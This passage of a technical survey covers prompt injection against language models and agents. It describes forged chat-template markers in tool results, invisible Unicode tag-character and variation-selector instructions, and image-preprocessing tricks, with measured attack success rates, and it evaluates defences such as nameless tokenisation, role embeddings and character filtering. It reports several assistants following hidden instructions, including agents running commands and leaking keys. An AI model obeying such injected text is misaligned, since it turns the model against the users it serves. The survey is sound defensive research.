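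Companies that sell closed models do not publish their templates, but attackers can still find ones that work. Deng and colleagues automated the search by querying the target and keeping the variants that succeeded. Their attacks had an average success rate of 79.8% against seven closed models on AgentDojo. They also tested 942 commercial agents and found 70 vulnerabilities. In one case, they put a forged template in the comments under public web pages, and an agent summarising one of the pages gave them full control of the cloud desktop it ran on. The vendor confirmed the fault.

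### Two audits of deployed tokenisers

Yang and colleagues tested 256 tokenisers, and each turned at least one string in a user message into a reserved token from its chat template. They started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub and excluded 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokeniser would not load without running the publisher's code. For each remaining tokeniser, they rendered test conversations to find which reserved tokens its template produces. They then put the corresponding strings into a user message, alone, inside sentences, with padding and in different Unicode forms.

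Developers usually recommend the Hugging Face library's split_special_tokens option, which encodes the strings of reserved tokens as ordinary text. With the option on, users could still forge the markers in 56.6% of the tokenisers.

This happens because the option affects only the added tokens that the tokeniser's configuration file labels as special. Developers generally label the turn markers this way, but many do not do so for the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning. This is probably because software often removes special tokens from a model's output before passing it on, and an agent program needs to find the tool calls there. As a result, the option does not protect the channel through which agents read strangers' text, and it raises no error when it skips a token. With the option on, markers could still be forged in 84.7% of the 59 Qwen tokenisers and 72.2% of the 18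 from DeepSeek, but in none of those from Meta, Google or OpenAI.

Zhan and colleagues audited a similar population, the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face whose tokenisers loaded without custom code. Many models share a tokeniser, so these had only 67 distinct configurations. In 33 of them, the option left between 1 and 19 tool or reasoning markers intact, with a median of four. Those 33 cover 255 of the 400 models, or 64%. The researchers counted a marker only if an attacker could add it to the prompt by writing its string in a message.

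The figures of 56.6% and 64% are close, but the samples are not independent, because both audits covered the most popular models. The audits also used slightly different tests. Yang and colleagues counted any reserved token that the template produced in their test conversations, whereas Zhan and colleagues counted only tokens for tools and reasoning. Still, two teams with different methods found the same gap in the same option, so there is little doubt about its cause. Both audits examined tokenisers as published, and operators may have added protections.

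### The fixed-bytes experiment

A forged marker might work because it reaches the model as a reserved token, or because its characters look like a boundary. Most attacks change both the tokens and the text. Zhan and colleagues note that when Chang and colleagues rewrote the template in look-alike Unicode characters, the attack's success rate against Qwen3 on AgentDojo fell from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same rate as the plain-text attack. The test could not separate the two explanations, because the new characters changed the text as well as the tokens.

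Zhan and colleagues tested the effect of the markers' encoding by keeping the text fixed. They took 400 cases of each of InjecAgent's two types, one in which the attacker's tool does direct harm and one in which it steals data. In every case, the tool result contained a forged boundary followed by the attacker's instruction. One version of the prompt encoded the forged markers as reserved tokens, and another as ordinary tokens. Both versions decode to the same bytes, so a person reading the logs could not tell them apart.

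Encoding the markers as ordinary text also lengthens the prompt by 7 to 33 tokens, depending on the model, and the extra length might itself weaken the attack. The researchers therefore added a control that keeps the reserved tokens but splits ordinary words near the start of the tool result into smaller pieces, until the prompt is exactly as long as the version with ordinary markers. They define the effect of the reserved tokens as the success rate in this control minus the success rate with ordinary markers. Zheng and colleagues had found that models usually perform well on oddly split words. If the splitting did any harm here, it would lower the control's success rate and make the effect look smaller than it is.

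Attack success rates in the direct-harm cases were as follows:

| Model | Reserved tokens | Control with extra tokens | Markers as ordinary text | No markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |

The extra tokens made almost no difference. The reserved tokens made a difference of 58 to 60 percentage points in the first three models, or 39 to 66 points when the data-stealing cases are included. For Llama, a forged template in ordinary tokens was less effective than plain text with no template. Moving the control's extra tokens right next to the markers narrowed the gap noticeably only for Llama, where it stayed above 40 points.

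In Qwen3-8B, using reserved tokens instead of ordinary-text markers raised attack success by only 8 points in the direct-harm cases and had no measurable effect in the data-stealing ones. This model recognises the forged turn from its spelling. When the researchers capitalised one letter in each ordinary-text marker, success fell by 39 points, compared with less than 10 in the other models. Qwen3-8B also writes out its reasoning before it acts. When the researchers switched the reasoning off, success with ordinary-text markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while success with reserved tokens rose slightly, widening the gap between the two to 50 points. Reasoning helped the attacker because the model used it to work out that a new turn had begun.

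Zhan and colleagues attribute the pattern to chat training, in which a reserved marker appears only where a turn really begins or ends. The model therefore learns to treat the token as a reliable sign of a new turn. Two further tests support this explanation. In three pairs of models compared before and after instruction tuning, the tuned model gave more weight to the reserved markers. In the second test, they left the tokens in place and replaced only the embedding at each marker. The attack remained nearly as effective when the replacement was the embedding of another reserved token. In Llama, even the embedding of the closest ordinary token restored the attack completely, at 98.4%, while the average embedding of the marker's ordinary pieces gave only 58.4%.

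The effect also appeared in AgentDojo, where an attack counts only if the agent reaches the attacker's goal. The reserved tokens raised the attack success rate by 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B, averaged over 409 pairs of user and attacker tasks. On the banking tasks, encoding the markers as ordinary text cut the success rate against Llama from 22.5% to 6.7%.

### Why an earlier study found no effect

Deng and colleagues had already tried something similar in February 2026 and concluded that the reserved tokens hardly matter. They selected cases in which their forged template worked on Qwen3-8B and a plain injection did not, then split each marker into single characters. The probability that the model would make the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. When they instead removed the brackets from the markers, it fell to 0.05%. They inferred that the attack relies on text shaped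 like a tag.

Zhan and colleagues split the markers the same way and counted completed attacks. Success against Qwen3-8B fell by 54 points relative to a control of equal length. They then measured the probability of the target call on their own cases, as Deng and colleagues had, and it fell only from 99.998% to 99.860%. Both results are therefore reproducible, and they conflict because the probability starts so close to 100% that it has almost no room to fall. In Llama, the same measure dropped from 95.5% to 55.7%. The way Deng and colleagues selected cases did not explain their null result, since selecting cases that way made the gap for Qwen3-8B larger.

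Another reason seems to lie in the measurement, which Zhan and colleagues reconstructed by forcing the model to begin a tool call and recording which tool it would name. This method cannot detect attacks that fail because the model calls no tool, and those made up nearly all the failures with ordinary markers in a related run on Qwen3-8B. The reconstruction may differ in detail from the original, which also used a template optimised by search, but it reproduces the original figures to within 0.13 points, and I find the explanation convincing. Deng and colleagues were partly right about Qwen3-8B, where spelling matters a great deal, but it is the least typical of the four models.

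### Why the other study found a small one

Yang and colleagues also compared the same markers encoded as reserved tokens and as ordinary text in five models, and found little difference for most attacks. They used 296 items from three tasks: judging the sentiment of a sentence, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions about a passage. At the end of the text they added an instruction to reply with a certain code. The models followed it 62.4% of the time with no markers, 92.8% with a forged user turn in ordinary tokens, and 99.9% with the same turn in reserved tokens. With misspelt markers, the rate was 93.0%. By this measure, imitating a boundary in ordinary text raised the rate by about 30 percentage points, and using reserved tokens raised it by only about 7 more.

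Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. Without the reserved tokens, the attack's success rate fell by 0.3 points in one study and 58 in the other. The task partly explains this gap. The study with the smaller drop asked the model only to reply with a harmless code, and the ordinary-text version of the attack already succeeded almost every time, so the reserved tokens could add little. The same ceiling effect kept Deng and colleagues from seeing the effect of the tokens.

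The effect of a forged turn also depends on the channel that carries it. Yang and colleagues put their forged user turn inside a user message, where instructions normally appear, so the forgery added little authority to the order. Zhan and colleagues put theirs inside a tool result, where instructions carry less authority. When Yang and colleagues forged a tool result instead, the attack succeeded 33.1% of the time with reserved tokens and 7.4% without them. Those averages cover only two models, because the other three templates have no role for tools. The success rate on Qwen3.8-27B was 66.2% with reserved tokens and 14.5% without, while Ministral-3-8B almost never followed the forged result in either form.

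The system message accounts for much of the rest. In the main test it only described the task. In a second test, Yang and colleagues added a warning that the user message was data and that the model should ignore any instructions in it. For Llama, this cut the plain injection's success rate to 4.1%, but a forged turn still succeeded 98.3% of the time in reserved tokens and 50.0% of the time in ordinary tokens. That gap of 48 points is close to what Zhan and colleagues found. For Ministral the gap was 76 points. The warning stopped nearly all attacks on Gemma-4-31B and almost none on GPT-OSS-20B, with or without reserved tokens. Where the warning did work against plain text, reserved tokens often got attacks past it.

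Some of the disagreement remains. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, a forged system turn succeeded against Llama 98.2% of the time when written in reserved tokens and 39.7% when encoded as ordinary text. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the figures were 25.7% and 90.9%. The role named in the turn does not easily explain this reversal, because when Zhan and colleagues replaced "system" with "user", the gap for Llama changed by less than 3 points. The studies also differ in channel, task and forged text, so it is unclear from their results which of these reversed the effect. Running Yang and colleagues' attacks inside tool results, with a control for extra tokens, would be a good way to find out. Until then, Zhan and colleagues' results are the better guide for agents, where the danger is that a stranger's text prompts a harmful action.

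### Cleaning the text

The oldest remedy is to search messages for markers and change them before tokenising. Yang and colleagues tested three versions: deleting the markers, replacing them with a placeholder, and escaping them with full-width look-alike characters. They compared these with a content encoder, which tokenises messages but cannot produce reserved tokens. The first three columns show attack success with the plain system message, averaged over the models. The last column shows how often a model correctly answered questions about text containing markers, such as how many markers it contained.

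| Defence | Forged user turn | Forged system turn | Forged tool result | Questions about markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 46.9% | 33.1% | 8.5% |
| Delete | 74.6% | 64.5% | 34.0% | 2.2% |
| Placeholder | 77.8% | 61.8% | 64.4% | 23.0% |
| Escape | 94.7% | 59.7% | 23.8% | 24.1% |
| Content encoder | 92.8% | 68.0% | 7.4% | 59.9% |

Deleting the markers was the best defence against a forged user turn, but it destroys part of the message. Most customers would never notice, but a developer who asks a model to explain a chat template or find a fault in a log would, because the model never receives the deleted text. An undefended model also does badly on such requests, because when it copies an end marker it produces the token that ends its own reply. Placeholders unexpectedly raised the success rate of forged tool results on Ministral from 0% to 76.7%.

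A filter also has to recognise every marker, and attackers can vary the spelling. Deng and colleagues tested a filter that strips tags from tool results. On one of the smaller Qwen models, the filter reduced their attack's success rate only from 55.8% to 50.0%, because their search found variants that it missed.

The Hugging Face option changes only the encoding, so it doesn't damage the message. It is a reasonable choice for models whose markers are all declared special, such as Llama 3.1, but an attacker can still forge a tool result in other models. Zhan and colleagues built an attack using only the markers that the option leaves intact, and the reserved tokens added 9 to 20 points in the four models they tested. This attack was considerably weaker than a forged system turn, so the option still removes the greater danger.

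### An encoder that cannot produce the markers

For reserved tokens, language models have an equivalent of the separate parameters that prevent SQL injection, because a token number is not part of the text and software can write it directly into the sequence. This contradicts David C's argument that language models have no such equivalent.

Yang and colleagues call their version nameless tokenisation. They copy the tokeniser and empty the copy's table of reserved strings, leaving the vocabulary and merges unchanged. To build the prompt, the software renders the template with placeholders where the messages will go, inserts the token number of each marker that the template produced, and encodes everything else, including the messages, with the copy. The copy cannot produce a reserved token from any text, so an attacker cannot get one by finding a new spelling of a marker. In a test on 16,415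 generated variations of the markers, ordinary tokenisation produced a reserved token for 27.3% of them, the Hugging Face option for 5.1%, and the copy for none.

The encoder does not affect text without markers. Every attack-free prompt in Yang and colleagues' tests produced the same tokens as before, and a similar encoder built by Zhan and colleagues changed nothing in 545 ordinary tool results from AgentDojo. Zhan and colleagues warn against skipping the table by calling the merging step directly. This also skips the steps that prepare the text, so spaces and accents disappear and an emoji produces no tokens. Tests that use only the marker strings would miss these errors. A few tokenisers, including Kimi-K2's, store reserved tokens in the base vocabulary, so emptying the table is not enough and the encoder must exclude those tokens explicitly.

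The guarantee covers tokens, not the model's behaviour. With the encoder in place, the average success rate of forged system turns rose from 46.9% to 68.0%. Yang and colleagues point out that the forged text now stays inside the user's turn instead of closing it, and the models were more likely to follow it there. The effect varied widely between models, with the rate rising from 8.8% to 51.7% for Gemma and falling from 100% to 71.3% for Qwen3.8. Every form of text cleaning in the table also raised the average, so the problem is not specific to the encoder.

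An attacker can also adapt by imitating the markers without using reserved tokens. Zhan and colleagues tried between 115 and 133 such alternative spellings for each model. The best ones brought the attack's success rate back up to 92.2% against Llama (98.0% without the defence) and 70.4% against GLM-4.5 (72.0% without it). In three of the four models, the best spelling replaced each marker with an ordinary token whose embedding is close to the marker's. Finding such tokens requires the model's weights, which anyone can download for these models. The encoder therefore does not make a tool result safe to obey, but it is still worth using by default, as Yang and colleagues recommend, because it stops the simplest forgery and has no drawback in ordinary use.

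### Teaching the model which text is data

Other remedies change the model. *StruQ* (2024) introduced structured queries, in which the developer supplies the instructions and the data separately. A front end combines them in a fixed format and deletes markers from the data, which has the drawback described above. The model is then trained to follow only the instructions. The trained models resisted a wide range of injections written by people, and were more resistant, though not immune, to attacks found by automated optimisation.

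Training of this kind teaches the model to respect a boundary but does not mark the tokens on either side of it. Role embeddings mark every token. A method called ISE adds a learned list of numbers to the embedding of each data token. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead rotates the embedding by 90 degrees, turning each pair of its numbers (x, y) into (−y, x), which adds no learned parameters. The word "forward" in an email then enters the model as a different list of numbers from "forward" in the developer's instructions. The software assigns roles by where the text came from, so a forged marker in the email cannot change them.

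Zverev and colleagues trained six models this way on ordinary instructions, without any examples of attacks. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of injections hidden in text, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. ISE made almost no difference on average. To check that the rotation was responsible, they gave the injected words the embeddings of instructions and changed nothing else. The model then followed the injections almost twice as often.

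Yang and colleagues tested both methods on forged markers, using models released with that work. A forged system turn succeeded 98.0% of the time against the standard model, 20.6% against ISE and never against ASIDE. But the ASIDE model answered only 74.7% of the attack-free items correctly, compared with 86.1% for the standard model, a larger drop than Zverev and colleagues had reported on their own benchmarks. Combining defences can also make a model more vulnerable to some attacks. Adding the content encoder to ISE cut the success rate of forged user turns from 26.0% to 2.0%, but raised that of forged system turns from 20.6% to 63.2%.

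Role embeddings require retraining, so an operator cannot just switch them on. They also require the software to know the source of every piece of text. Zverev and colleagues limited their tests to a single instruction and a single piece of data. An agent's conversation has many turns, and text that arrives as data in one turn, such as a list of tasks the user has asked it to carry out, may be something the agent should act on in the next.

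## Can a model read characters that a person cannot see?

Anyone who reads the raw text of an email can see a forged marker, but Unicode also contains characters that do not appear on screen. In the summer of 2026, Gemini, Grok and one of the Qwen models followed instructions written entirely in these characters. Other assistants ignored the hidden text, and one warned the user about it.

### Why the screen and the encoding differ

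What a person sees depends on the font and the display software. In most fonts the Latin a and the Cyrillic а look identical, but they have different Unicode code points and become different tokens. Unicode also has full-width and mathematical copies of the Latin letters, which look slightly odd but are easy to read.

Some characters only affect how their neighbours appear. A zero-width joiner links several emoji into one picture, such as a family, and a zero-width non-joiner separates two Persian letters that would otherwise connect. Direction controls let Arabic or Hebrew, which run from right to left, share a line with English. They can also make text appear in a different order from how it is stored. According to GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021), an attacker can use them to swap pieces of a program on screen, so that the code a reviewer reads differs from what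 the computer runs.

Variation selectors are Unicode characters that choose between versions of the character before them, for example whether a heart appears as a plain symbol or a coloured emoji. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that they have no visible effect after an ordinary letter, so a sender can put a long string of them after one character without a reader seeing it. Unicode has 256 variation selectors, enough for each to stand for a different byte value in hidden text. *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026), by the cybersecurity company FireTail, describes text hidden inside an emoji in this way.

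The tag block is the simplest to write in, because it has an invisible counterpart for every letter, digit and punctuation mark in ASCII, the basic English character set. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* explains that these characters originally marked the language of a text. They now specify the region in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales. The English flag is a black flag emoji followed by the invisible letters "gbeng" and a closing tag. Software that does not support tags should draw nothing, so an English sentence written in tag characters takes up no space on the screen.

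*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. Of these, 130 were invisible in all three, though some may show up in other programs.

### How a model comes to read them

A byte-level tokeniser passes on all these characters because it has a token for every byte. In UTF-8, a tag letter takes four bytes. The first three are the same for every letter of the English alphabet, and the last identifies the letter. The tag letters are therefore a regular substitution for the ordinary alphabet, which a model could learn from fairly few examples. Promptfoo's *ASCII Smuggling for LLMs* attributes models' ability to read tag characters to the presence of these characters in their training data. This is plausible, but confirming it would require access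 to that data.

To read hidden characters, a model must receive them and work out what they spell. Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* reports that SWE-1, one of the models offered in the coding tool Windsurf, could detect the hidden characters but not interpret them as instructions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 followed the instructions in the same tool, so a more capable model can be easier to attack.

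A model that can run code can also read hidden text by writing a program to decode it. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) gave five models trivia questions containing an invisible instruction to reply with a wrong answer. Half the instructions used tag characters. The rest were in binary, with two zero-width characters standing for 0 and 1 and eight of them for each letter. Across all conditions with hidden text, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the hidden answer 16.9% of the time without tools and 71.2% when it could run Python. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 0.8% to 49.2%. The models that complied usually wrote a short program to decode the text.

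These averages include prompts that told the model about the hidden characters or explained how to decode them. When prompts gave no such help, the models complied at most 1.1% of the time without tools and at most 11% with them. An attacker who controls only a web page cannot add decoding instructions to the developer's prompt, so the higher figures mainly measure what models can decode.

### From misread text to hidden instructions

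Attackers first used these characters to make programs misread text that people could read correctly. In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher and colleagues sorted the attacks into four groups: look-alikes, invisible characters, reordering, and control characters that delete their neighbours. In *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), Abdelnabi and Fritz adapted these attacks for use against automatic fact-checkers. They altered the relevant sentences in the evidence so that the program would fail to find or use them, while a person would read them as before.

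Models can read Unicode tag characters, which people cannot see. Riley Goodside demonstrated this against ChatGPT on 11 January 2024, according to Cisco's *understanding and mitigating unicode tag prompt injection*. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggling and Hidden Prompt Instructions* soon pointed out that models could also write hidden text, which gives an attacker a way to extract data. Microsoft had fixed a flaw of this kind in Copilot by August 2024, according to Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024). Karliner's *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (March 2025) described hidden instructions in the configuration files of coding assistants.

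### Which assistants still obey

*On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026) provides the broadest recent comparison, using a tool for teachers that hides an instruction in homework assignments. The instruction was to start the reply with a reminder about honest work and end it with a fixed code, so a student who pasted the assignment into a chatbot and submitted the reply unread would submit the code too. The hidden text survived copying through Word, Google Docs, PDF, email and the main course websites, but not through posts on X.

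| Model | Reaction to the hidden instruction |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 | Followed it in 6 of 6 trials each |
| Qwen3-235B | Followed it in 12 of 12 trials |
| DeepSeek V3 and V3.1, Mistral Codestral | Followed it in fewer than half of trials |
| Claude Opus 5 | Warned the user and did not follow it |
| GPT-5 series, including GPT-5.6 Sol | No reaction |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Large | No reaction |

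The samples are small, and for some of the older models Aiersilan and colleagues combined their own trials with other people's reports. They also say that Llama did not respond because its tokeniser does not preserve the characters. That is doubtful for Llama 3, whose byte-level tokeniser can represent any text. More likely, the model received the bytes but could not interpret them, or the hosting service had removed them.

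OpenAI's models probably never receive tag characters. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, an August 2025 post, says that its author had reported the problem to every major vendor and that only OpenAI seemed to have fixed it for all applications using its models. Graves's results support this: GPT-5.2 almost never followed text written in tag characters, even with tools and full decoding rules, but followed the zero-width version about 70% of the time when it had tools and a hint. A filter that removes only tag characters would explain these results more simply than Graves's suggestion that OpenAI's tokenisers treat the two kinds of character differently.

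The evidence on older Claude models conflicts. Aiersilan and colleagues rate Claude 3, 3.5 and 4 as following the hidden text every time, but FireTail found Claude resilient in 2025, according to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 hardly ever followed the hidden instruction in Graves's tests when they had no hints or tools. Differences between the tasks may explain much of the conflict. Graves's hidden instruction contradicted the visible question, whereas the teachers' version only added two lines to an answer the model would have given anyway.

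Anthropic's products have since changed. In February 2026, Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* tested a skill, a file of instructions that gives an agent an extra ability, with a command hidden in invisible text. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the command in a setup that approved such actions automatically. In a repeat test on 10 February, Claude Code consistently detected the invisible text and refused, but the claude.ai website had no such protection for skills. By August, Claude Opus 5 was telling users that their message contained hidden characters and summarising the instructions they encoded.

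### Google's position

Google has given different answers to different researchers. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* says that Google accepted a report about hidden instructions as a valid bug in February 2024. Models were less capable then, and the post says that Google's models began to follow such text frequently with Gemini 2.5 in 2025. According to Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini*, FireTail reported the problem again on 18 September 2025. Google replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that a fix would not make its users less prone to such attacks. The OECD's incident record, *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025), lists the refusal to fix the problem under 8 October.

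One of FireTail's examples fits Google's description fairly well, because the harm depends on a person believing what Gemini tells them. In *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, vict0ni explains that an attacker sends a calendar invitation with the visible title "Meeting", which Gemini reads to the user as "Meeting. It is optional." The researchers could also replace the organiser's name and the meeting link in what Gemini reported, and the victim did not have to accept the invitation first.

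But Google's answer fails for agents. Jules, Google's coding agent, works on problem reports that people post on GitHub. In a test described in the Jules post, invisible text in one of these reports made the agent add a function that the visible text did not request, then compile and run the program. No one had to be deceived. Google should have treated the problem as a security fault, because otherwise every application built on Gemini needs its own filter. Sourcegraph had to add one to its coding agent, Amp, after a researcher used hidden text to make Amp send out a secret key.

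### What normalisation fixes

Unicode's standard forms solve the smaller problem of characters that can be encoded in more than one way. NFC, for example, converts both encodings of é to a single one, so they produce the same tokens, without changing how the text looks.

NFKC goes further and replaces characters that Unicode classes as variants of others. It turns full-width and mathematical letters into ordinary ones, which undoes some disguises. It also turns "10²" into "102", so the model receives 102 instead of 100. A developer can safely apply NFC to most messages, but NFKC is better suited to search and to copies that a filter inspects. Using it only on the filter's copy has a drawback, because the filter and the model then receive different text.

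Neither form turns a Cyrillic а into a Latin a, because they are separate letters. NFKC also leaves tag characters in place, as trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* points out, so it gives no protection to a developer who relies on it to remove them.

### Removing the characters

The direct remedy is to delete hidden characters. As with invalid bytes, this has to happen before a filter inspects the text.

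Deleting tag characters in a single pass can leave some behind. Java stores each tag character as two halves, and AWS shows that an attacker can place one complete tag character between the halves of another. When a program deletes the inner character, the outer halves join to form a new one. AWS therefore repeats the deletion until the text stops changing, and also removes any stray halves.

Deleting tag characters turns the flags of England, Scotland and Wales into plain black flags and changes hardly anything else. But a filter for tags alone is too narrow, because Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* shows how to encode any text with just two other invisible characters. Removing unassigned characters, the numbers to which Unicode has given no meaning, is sensible but does not catch these two, because both have a legitimate function.

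Removing every zero-width character does more harm. Graves warns that it damages Indic scripts, which use joiners to control how letters combine, and splits some emoji into their parts. In Persian, removing a non-joiner can change the spelling of a word. A better filter would check the context, and could allow tags only in the three flag sequences, joiners only between characters that they can affect, and one variation selector after a character that has variants. These rules form a small grammar for invisible characters, and LangSec's method works well here even though nobody can write a grammar for the whole message. Someone could still hide a little information in valid sequences, but not a readable English sentence in tags.

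A developer can instead list the permitted characters for a field with a narrow purpose. A British postcode needs only letters, digits and a space, so the form can reject everything else, including look-alikes. This does not work for a chatbot that accepts every language. It can still flag words that mix Latin and Cyrillic letters, though this will cause some false alarms.

### Warnings and other signs

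Showing people the hidden text lets them decide what to do about it and preserves the evidence of an attack. GitHub (2025) displays a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode and advises users to open them in an editor that reveals the characters. The warning does not help with look-alike characters, which display normally. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer program, wrote in *detecting malicious unicode* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025) that the warning did not help in his case.

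Frequent warnings also lose their effect. The skills post reports a scan of two public collections of skills, which found invisible characters but no hidden instructions. Most of the characters were part of ordinary emoji, and a few were test cases for security scanners. The post's scanner therefore gives a serious warning only for long runs of tags or large numbers of hidden characters.

Users can also tell the model to ignore instructions inside pasted text. Aiersilan and colleagues tried three wordings of this on Gemini and Grok, and the models followed the hidden instruction in 4 of 51 trials. When the user instead asked for an answer with no reminders or extra lines, Grok 4.5 still followed the hidden instruction in 5 of 6 trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 6. The hidden instruction was harmless and was not designed to get round the warning, so a determined attacker would probably succeed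 more often than 4 times in 51.

Token counts can also help detect disguised text, because tokenisers split unfamiliar strings into many short tokens. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) gives an English passage of 613 characters that takes 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. The same passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token, when each letter is shifted three places along the alphabet. Zychlinski and Kainan tested about 20,000 English prompts and five disguised versions of each, including reversed text and binary code. A threshold between 2.7 and 2.9 characters per token, depending on the tokeniser, separated normal from disguised prompts with at least 99% accuracy.

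Zychlinski and Kainan did not test invisible characters, but their method, which flags text with few characters per token, should detect a long run of them. In most of the tokenisers that *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* examined, more than 90% of variation selectors take four tokens each, or a quarter of a character per token. An average over the whole message could still miss them. For example, an email with 2,400 visible characters in 500 tokens and 60 hidden selectors in another 240 averages 3.3 characters per token, which is above the threshold. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest measuring a few tokens at a time, which would expose the hidden selectors.

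Normal Chinese and Arabic text also has few characters per token, so the threshold cannot distinguish it from disguised English. The researchers first identify such text with GPT-2's tokeniser, but they do not try to detect disguised messages within it. Emoji made of several joined characters could also cause false alarms. Calculating the ratio adds little computation because the service has to tokenise the message anyway, but a low ratio is a better reason to inspect a message than to reject it.

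## How does image preprocessing decide which picture the model sees?

A picture can carry hidden instructions without any unusual characters, because the model receives a processed version of the file that a person opens. The front end decodes the file, turns the picture upright, removes any transparency, converts the colours, resizes the result and cuts it into patches. Each step changes or discards something, and the software that displays the picture to a person may do the same step differently. Resizing gives an attacker the most control, and in August 2025 security researchers used it to extract a user's calendar data through a Google product.

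### Decoding, orientation, transparency and colour

One file can hold several pictures. Many cameras store a small preview inside each photograph, and a file browser may show the preview while the front end decodes the main picture. If someone edits only one of the two, the person and the model see different pictures. A person watching an animated GIF sees all its frames, but if the front end keeps only the first, the model misses anything that appears later. That first frame may also flash past too quickly for a person to read.

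Phones usually store a photograph as the sensor captured it and add a tag that records which way up it should go. Viewing software follows the tag, but image libraries differ. Pillow, a widely used Python library, leaves the pixels as stored unless the developer asks it to rotate them, while OpenCV, another common library, rotates them by default. If the front end ignores the tag, the customer from the first section sees an upright bill on her phone, but the model receives it sideways. An attacker can exploit this mismatch by storing text upright with a tag that turns it upside down on screen, where a person is less likely to read it.

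Transparency can hide text completely from a person viewing an image. Each pixel in a PNG file can have an alpha value, which sets how opaque it is, as well as red, green and blue values. A pixel with an alpha of zero shows only the background, but its colour values stay in the file. Pillow's ordinary conversion to red, green and blue drops the alpha value and keeps the colours, so a sentence written in fully transparent pixels is invisible on screen but visible in the picture the model receives.

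Preprocessing can also hide text that the user can see. A diagram with black labels on a transparent background is easy to read on a white page, but if the front end fills the transparent areas with black, the model receives a black rectangle. Filling them with white keeps black labels visible but hides white ones, which a person using dark mode can read. The developer therefore has to choose one background and show the user the picture on it.

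Colour conversion mostly causes small differences. A photograph may include a colour profile, which defines the colours its numbers represent, and a front end that ignores the profile passes on slightly different shades. Conversion to greyscale, which some document-reading programs still use, can do more damage. The usual formula adds about 30% of the red value, 59% of the green and 11% of the blue. Most people can read bright red text (value 255) on a green background (value 130), but both colours convert to a grey of 76, so the program receives a blank area. Conversely, text that differs from its background by two or three levels out of 256 is practically invisible to a person, but the numbers that reach the model still differ.

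### What resizing keeps

The front end then fits the picture to a size the model can process. It may crop the picture, which removes edges that a person still sees. It may also cut a large picture into tiles and add a reduced copy of the whole. OpenAI's high-detail setting adds such tiles, according to *Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026). Tiles preserve small print that a person may be unable to read when viewing the whole picture on a laptop screen. However, a word that crosses the edge of a tile reaches the model in two pieces.

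The front end also shrinks most pictures. If it reduces a picture from 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 500 by 500, each pixel of the small picture stands for a block of 8 by 8, or 64, pixels in the file. The simplest method, nearest neighbour, copies one pixel from each block and ignores the other 63. It reads only 250,000 of the file's 16 million pixels, so anyone who controls those 1.6% can determine the whole small picture.

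This method also creates false patterns in pictures that nobody has tampered with. If every eighth column of a picture is black and the rest are white, it looks light grey from a normal distance. Nearest neighbour reads only every eighth column, so the small picture is entirely black or entirely white, depending on where the reading starts. This is called aliasing, and it also affects sound. According to the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, samples can represent a pattern reliably only if there are at least two per repetition. With one sample every eight pixels, the finest stripes that can survive repeat every 16 pixels, and any finer pattern may come out as a different one.

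Averaging all 64 pixels avoids this. The stripes then become a light grey of 223 on a scale from 0 to 255, close to what a person sees. Each pixel has a weight of one sixty-fourth, so turning a single pixel black in a white block lowers the result only from 255 to 251. To make the output pixel black, an attacker would have to blacken the whole block, which would be plainly visible.

Two other common methods, bilinear and bicubic, combine several neighbouring pixels. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, derived a limit on the share of a picture that any method reads. If the method looks at a window w pixels wide and the picture shrinks by a factor of r in each direction, the share is at most (w/r)². For the eightfold reduction above, the formula gives these limits:

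| Method | Window width in pixels | Largest share of the file read |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1.6% |
| Bilinear, fixed window | 2 | 6.3% |
| Bicubic, fixed window | 4 | 25% |
| Area averaging | 8 | 100% |

Libraries can implement the same resizing method differently. In the versions that Quiring and colleagues examined, OpenCV and the machine-learning framework TensorFlow kept the bilinear window at two pixels however much the picture shrank. Pillow widened the window in proportion, so that it covered every pixel. Two programs that both use "bilinear" resizing can therefore produce different pictures from the same file, which also causes trouble when a model is trained with one library and deployed with another.

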